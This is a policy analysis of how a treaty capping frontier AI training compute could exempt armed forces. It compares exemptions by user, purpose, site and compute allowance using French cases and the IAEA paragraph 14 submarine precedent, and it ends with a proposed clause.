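If France signed a limit on frontier AI but asked to exempt its armed forces, the other governments would want to know how much otherwise forbidden training the exemption could allow. That would depend on the wording. A clause could exempt by user, covering anything that a party's armed forces train or commission. It could exempt by purpose, covering AI for systems that use or suppress force, as in the French ministry's definition of June 2026. It could exempt by place, keeping inspectors out of a list of declared classified sites. Or it could exempt by scale, giving each party's armed forces a small allowance of computation above the ceiling.

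A working defence exemption would protect the military work France can't do without, make it hard to train a civilian model under military cover, and let other governments check that France was complying. Four cases show where the designs differ. They assume the limits in the MIRI draft, which caps training at 10^24 FLOP for a new model and 10^23 for further training of an existing one, and requires foreign approval for anything above 10^22.

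| Case | By user | By purpose | By place | By scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral trains a base model on a civilian cluster and AMIAD fine-tunes it | Fine-tuning exempt, without limit | Exempt for a missile, not for a translator | Exempt at Asgard | Allowed beyond 10^23 until the allowance runs out |
| The ministry pays Mistral to train above the ceiling | Exempt if the clause covers contractors | Not exempt, on a plain reading | Exempt only inside a declared site | Allowed, but not at the frontier |
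| Helsing trains a drone model in France for the German forces | Depends on whether Germany is a party | Exempt | Exempt only inside a declared site | No help, as the run is under the ceiling but may still need approval |
| A cyberdefence agent needs the best model available | Exempt | Not exempt, unless "force" includes cyber operations | Existing models only, with more training at Asgard | Existing models only, with more training |

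### Exempting the ministry or its weapons

French negotiators would probably ask first for an exemption by user, because it would protect everything the forces do, including cyber operations. But it would prevent almost no evasion. Mistral could end a civilian run just under the ceiling and hand the model to AMIAD, which could go on training it for months and call the work fine-tuning. If Asgard has 1,000 chips, as assumed earlier, it would add 10^25 FLOP in ten months. *International Agreements on AI Safety* also records a dispute among specialists over whether a threshold should count only the first training run or also the computation that developers spend on improving and running the model.

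If the ministry paid Mistral for a model above the limit, civilian customers could benefit from it without buying it. Engineers could use its output to build a smaller civilian model, whose training run would stay within the limit. The treaty would have to forbid this, and an outsider would find it very hard to detect.

The only evidence that a training run was military would be a certificate from the government that wanted it. Arms exporters rely on similar certificates, but inspectors can at least look for the missiles a buyer receives. The Helsing case also raises the question of whose armed forces the exemption would cover. If it covered any country's, a state outside the treaty could have a contractor in France train its models. If it covered only those of the treaty's parties, Germany would have to sign before Helsing could use it.

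An exemption by purpose sounds narrower, but one that followed the June definition would cover the weapons that least need a large model and would probably leave out network defence.

A defence exemption would also be the hardest kind to check, because training for a weapon and training for office work look alike from outside. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to see the training data and perhaps the weapon, the things the ministry most wants to hide.

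*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes the reverse of an exemption, limiting computation for military AI only. It argues that limits on general-purpose models are too contentious, and hypothesises that computation may track particular risks more closely in military systems. Such a rule would bind the ministry but not Mistral. It would face the same difficulty as an exemption, because a developer who wanted to avoid the limit would describe the model as civilian.

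### The submarine exemption

Nuclear safeguards already include an exemption by purpose for armed forces. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that their nuclear material does not go into weapons. Their agreements with the agency follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Its paragraph 14, often numbered Article 14 in individual agreements, lets a state take material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons, most obviously fuel for submarine reactors.

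The state first tells the agency what it intends to do, making clear that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes and that it won't make weapons with it while safeguards are off. The two sides then settle, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will lapse. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has to agree to the timing, procedures and reporting, but its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

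Paragraph 14 therefore lifts the inspections but not the ban, so a state that uses it for submarines still may not build a bomb. An AI clause on the same pattern would keep inspectors away from Asgard while leaving France bound by the ceiling.

Nobody had to find out how well paragraph 14 works until September 2021, when Australia told the IAEA that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help under the AUKUS pact. *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (Rauf, 2026) describes eight submarines whose reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, enriched to between 93 and 97%. Rauf, a former IAEA official, calls paragraph 14 a loophole. *INFCIRC/1213*, a paper opposing the pact, circulated by the IAEA, put the fuel at four tonnes, enough for 160 nuclear devices at the agency's usual figure of 25 kilograms each.

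China has led the opposition. In 2025 it wrote to the IAEA asking for discussions among governments on any use of Article 14. The three partners reply that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that the agency may negotiate with a member in confidence. They also promise that the finished arrangement will go to the agency's board "for appropriate action", according to the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), a British foreign ministry statement. Rauf writes that the partners first claimed they would set the standard for every other state, then narrowed this to their own programme after China and others objected. More than four years on, he found little sign that the agency's members knew the technical details.

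Australia has voluntarily narrowed the exemption. Australia will not enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or make fuel for the submarines, according to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. It will receive the fuel inside complete, welded power units, and nobody could use that fuel in a weapon without chemical processing in plants that Australia does not have. The United States and Britain may not transfer anything until an Article 14 arrangement is in place. Rauf asks whether a later Australian government could reverse these promises.

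Other states have followed. Brazil has invoked the provision for a submarine programme that uses low-enriched uranium and French help with construction. South Korea notified the agency in September 2026 that it wanted to begin talks (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). China objected at the board in November, calling South Korea's project the second case after AUKUS (VOA, *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*). The European Union praised Seoul's reporting. France therefore has some interest in a permissive reading of the clause, both as Brazil's partner and as a member of the EU.

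The agency and its members have never defined the military activities that the clause allows. Rauf noted in InDepthNews in 2021 that people generally read it to cover ships, submarines, military space vehicles, and reactors for bases or isolated radar stations. An AI clause for "systems that use force" would face the same pressure sooner, because new military uses of AI appear every few months.

More than fifty years after the IAEA wrote the clause, no country has concluded an arrangement under it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. The exemption hasn't ruined the treaty, but hardly anyone had the means to use it before 2021. By contrast, every army with a few hundred chips could use an AI exemption as soon as the agreement took effect.

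Uranium is also easier to safeguard than a model. An inspector can account for it by weight, and it can be returned to safeguards later. A model can be copied in minutes, so France could never prove that it had returned the only copy. Chips are a better parallel to uranium. A South Korean official told the newspaper that Washington would not supply nuclear material if the talks with the IAEA went badly. American chip exporters could put the same condition on processors for an exempt site.

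### Exempting places

An exemption for particular sites would build on this parallel. France would list its classified computing sites, and inspectors would control what went into them but would not check what happened inside. This is close to ideal for AMIAD's ordinary work, because Mistral's civilian cluster would stay under full inspection, and AMIAD could take a model trained there and fine-tune it at Asgard without inspectors reading its data.

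The list of exempt sites has to be short and hard to change. Otherwise the ministry could pay Mistral to train above the ceiling and declare the company's own data centre a classified site for the length of the run. With a short list, Helsing would have to either bring German recordings to a French military computer, which Berlin might not allow, or train elsewhere under the ordinary rules.

A fixed list of exempt sites can be checked fairly well. Satellites can monitor the buildings, and inspectors can count chips on delivery. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), like similar studies, suggests leaving small clusters out of monitoring, but it also explains that engineers are getting better at training one model across several of them. The chip count therefore has to cover all of a party's exempt sites together.

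A defence exemption would make secret data centres harder to find, because a government could explain suspicious purchases of chips, cooling equipment or electricity as supplies for an exempt site. Some secret sites might escape detection even without an exemption. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips, but are unsure about those with 1,000, the size assumed here for Asgard. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that inspectors would struggle to find a data centre that is underwater or otherwise well hidden.

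The main weakness of a defence exemption is that some classified sites are enormous. El Capitan, the American supercomputer in California that HPE built to simulate nuclear weapons, has about 44,500 AMD processors, each roughly as fast as an H100. At 40% utilisation, it would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling in about sixteen hours and could match Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, 5×10^26 FLOP, in eleven months. An exemption for classified sites without a limit on size would let the United States train a frontier model on a machine it already owns.

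### A military allowance

An exemption defined by scale would set that limit directly. Armed forces have accepted numerical limits before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, an agreement that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical thresholds.

If each party's armed forces could use 3×10^24 FLOP a year for training that the ordinary limits forbid, France could train one base model a year on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, or run three months of training in simulated air combat or network defence on Asgard at its assumed size. This allowance is thirty times what the MIRI draft permits for further training of an existing model, but less than a hundredth of the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. Paying Mistral to train a model within it would give the ministry the fallback that Rondepierre wants if a supplier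 cuts France off, but not a frontier model.

A yearly defence allowance of 3×10^24 FLOP would need rules to stop governments from saving it up for ten years or pooling it with allies. If the seven states that founded the EFAI laboratory pooled theirs for one year, they would have 2.1×10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU AI Act's threshold. The allowance would also have to shrink. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, three years from now 3×10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 8×10^25 today.

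An allowance alone is difficult to verify, because inspectors would have to know how much computation each military run had used, which means reading job records inside the classified site. It also doesn't address the approval rule, which Helsing's drone model could trigger while staying far below the ceiling.

### What Washington and Beijing would claim

If France obtained a defence exemption, other countries would use it too. The United States and China would want the same wording, and neither government could easily explain to its generals why France had an exemption and their own country did not.

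If the exemption were based on the user, the Pentagon could commission a model of any scale from any American laboratory. The line between military and commercial customers would be even less clear in China, where official policy is to share technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Both governments would be breaking the spirit of the agreement but not its terms. Each would suspect the other of doing so and would therefore have a reason to start early.

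A defence exemption would remove much of the point of a limit. People who fear losing control of a very capable model have just as much reason to fear it when the military owns the model. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, and a military laboratory would run the same kind of tests with less outside scrutiny.

A wide exemption would also serve France badly. The country with the most chips gains the most from any right to train without limit, and El Capitan has more than twenty times as many processors as EXA1 HE, the French machine that does similar work. A complete exemption for the armed forces would keep Asgard free of limits, but it would also let two much larger rivals go on as before.

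A treaty that stopped civilian laboratories but exempted armies would probably still slow the leaders, provided nobody could sell a military model, because commercial customers pay for most frontier training. Governments would have to find tens of billions from their own budgets to replace that money, and some would decide not to. An agreement that exempts armies may also be the only kind that armies let their governments sign. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that states become more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of their sovereignty, and ranks sovereignty above ease of verification. The case for an exemption is strongest for a treaty meant to last a few years, because over a decade Washington and Beijing could both afford a military programme.

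Reciprocity is less of a problem for an allowance, because the damage is limited even if every party claims it. The parties would then argue about its size. France would want every party to have the same amount, which would put it level with two much stronger powers. The United States might want an allowance in proportion to its armed forces. Its defence budget is roughly fifteen times France's, so if France were allowed 3×10^24 FLOP, the United States could seek 4.5×10^25, well above Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

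### The draft that does best

The clause that survives most of these objections combines place with scale, and takes from paragraph 14 the rule that the agency receives reports but does not give approval. It might read as follows, with figures that are only illustrative:

1. Each party names the sites where its armed forces and their contractors may train without inspection of code or data. Together the sites hold no more than 1,000 chips as fast as an H100.
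2. Training at these sites beyond the ordinary limits may use 3×10^24 FLOP a year. A party may not save this allowance or combine it with another party's, and the figure falls each year as algorithms improve.
3. Nobody may sell or publish a model that has used the allowance, or use its output to train a model elsewhere.
4. The party reports its yearly total. Inspectors count the chips, but may not refuse permission or ask what a model is for.

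AMIAD could fine-tune Mistral's models at Asgard much as it does now. The ministry could pay Mistral to train a modest model above the ceiling. If France and Germany agreed on who could see the recordings, Helsing could train a drone model at a French site without American or Chinese approval. French negotiators would give up little more than Asgard's chip count.

The warhead simulator is harder to fit in. EXA1 HE has about 1,900 chips, which exceeds the cap, and France would not agree to switch it off. The treaty would need a separate way to show that a simulation machine was not training large models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that could let a sensitive facility prove this without revealing its work, as long as its data could not leave for processing elsewhere. Scher and colleagues, relying on an earlier estimate,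 expect such chip mechanisms to need two to five years of development to withstand a competent state. Until then, other governments would have to trust France about EXA1 HE, and France would have to trust the United States about El Capitan, which would require much more trust.

The clause also can't reliably stop a party from exceeding its allowance. A thousand chips running all year at 40% utilisation perform about 1.3×10^25 operations, four times the allowance, and without job records inspectors would not notice if a party used them all on one model. Halving the number of chips would halve that total, but it would also halve AMIAD's capacity for everyday work.

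French cyber forces would benefit least from a defence exemption. They could take the best open-weight model and train it further for three months, but they could not produce a new base model to match a rival outside the treaty. Instead of an exemption, Finke proposes a right to withdraw when extraordinary events occur, with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. France would prefer this to the MIRI draft's exit terms. But if Mistral needed two months to train a model, as it did for Mistral Large 4, French forces would wait six months for a model that would probably still be behind the attacker's.

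Other governments would also accept a cyber risk. Three months of secret training could turn a strong published model into a better tool for breaking into networks than any civilian laboratory was allowed to build. Under this clause, nobody outside the ministry would be able to test it.
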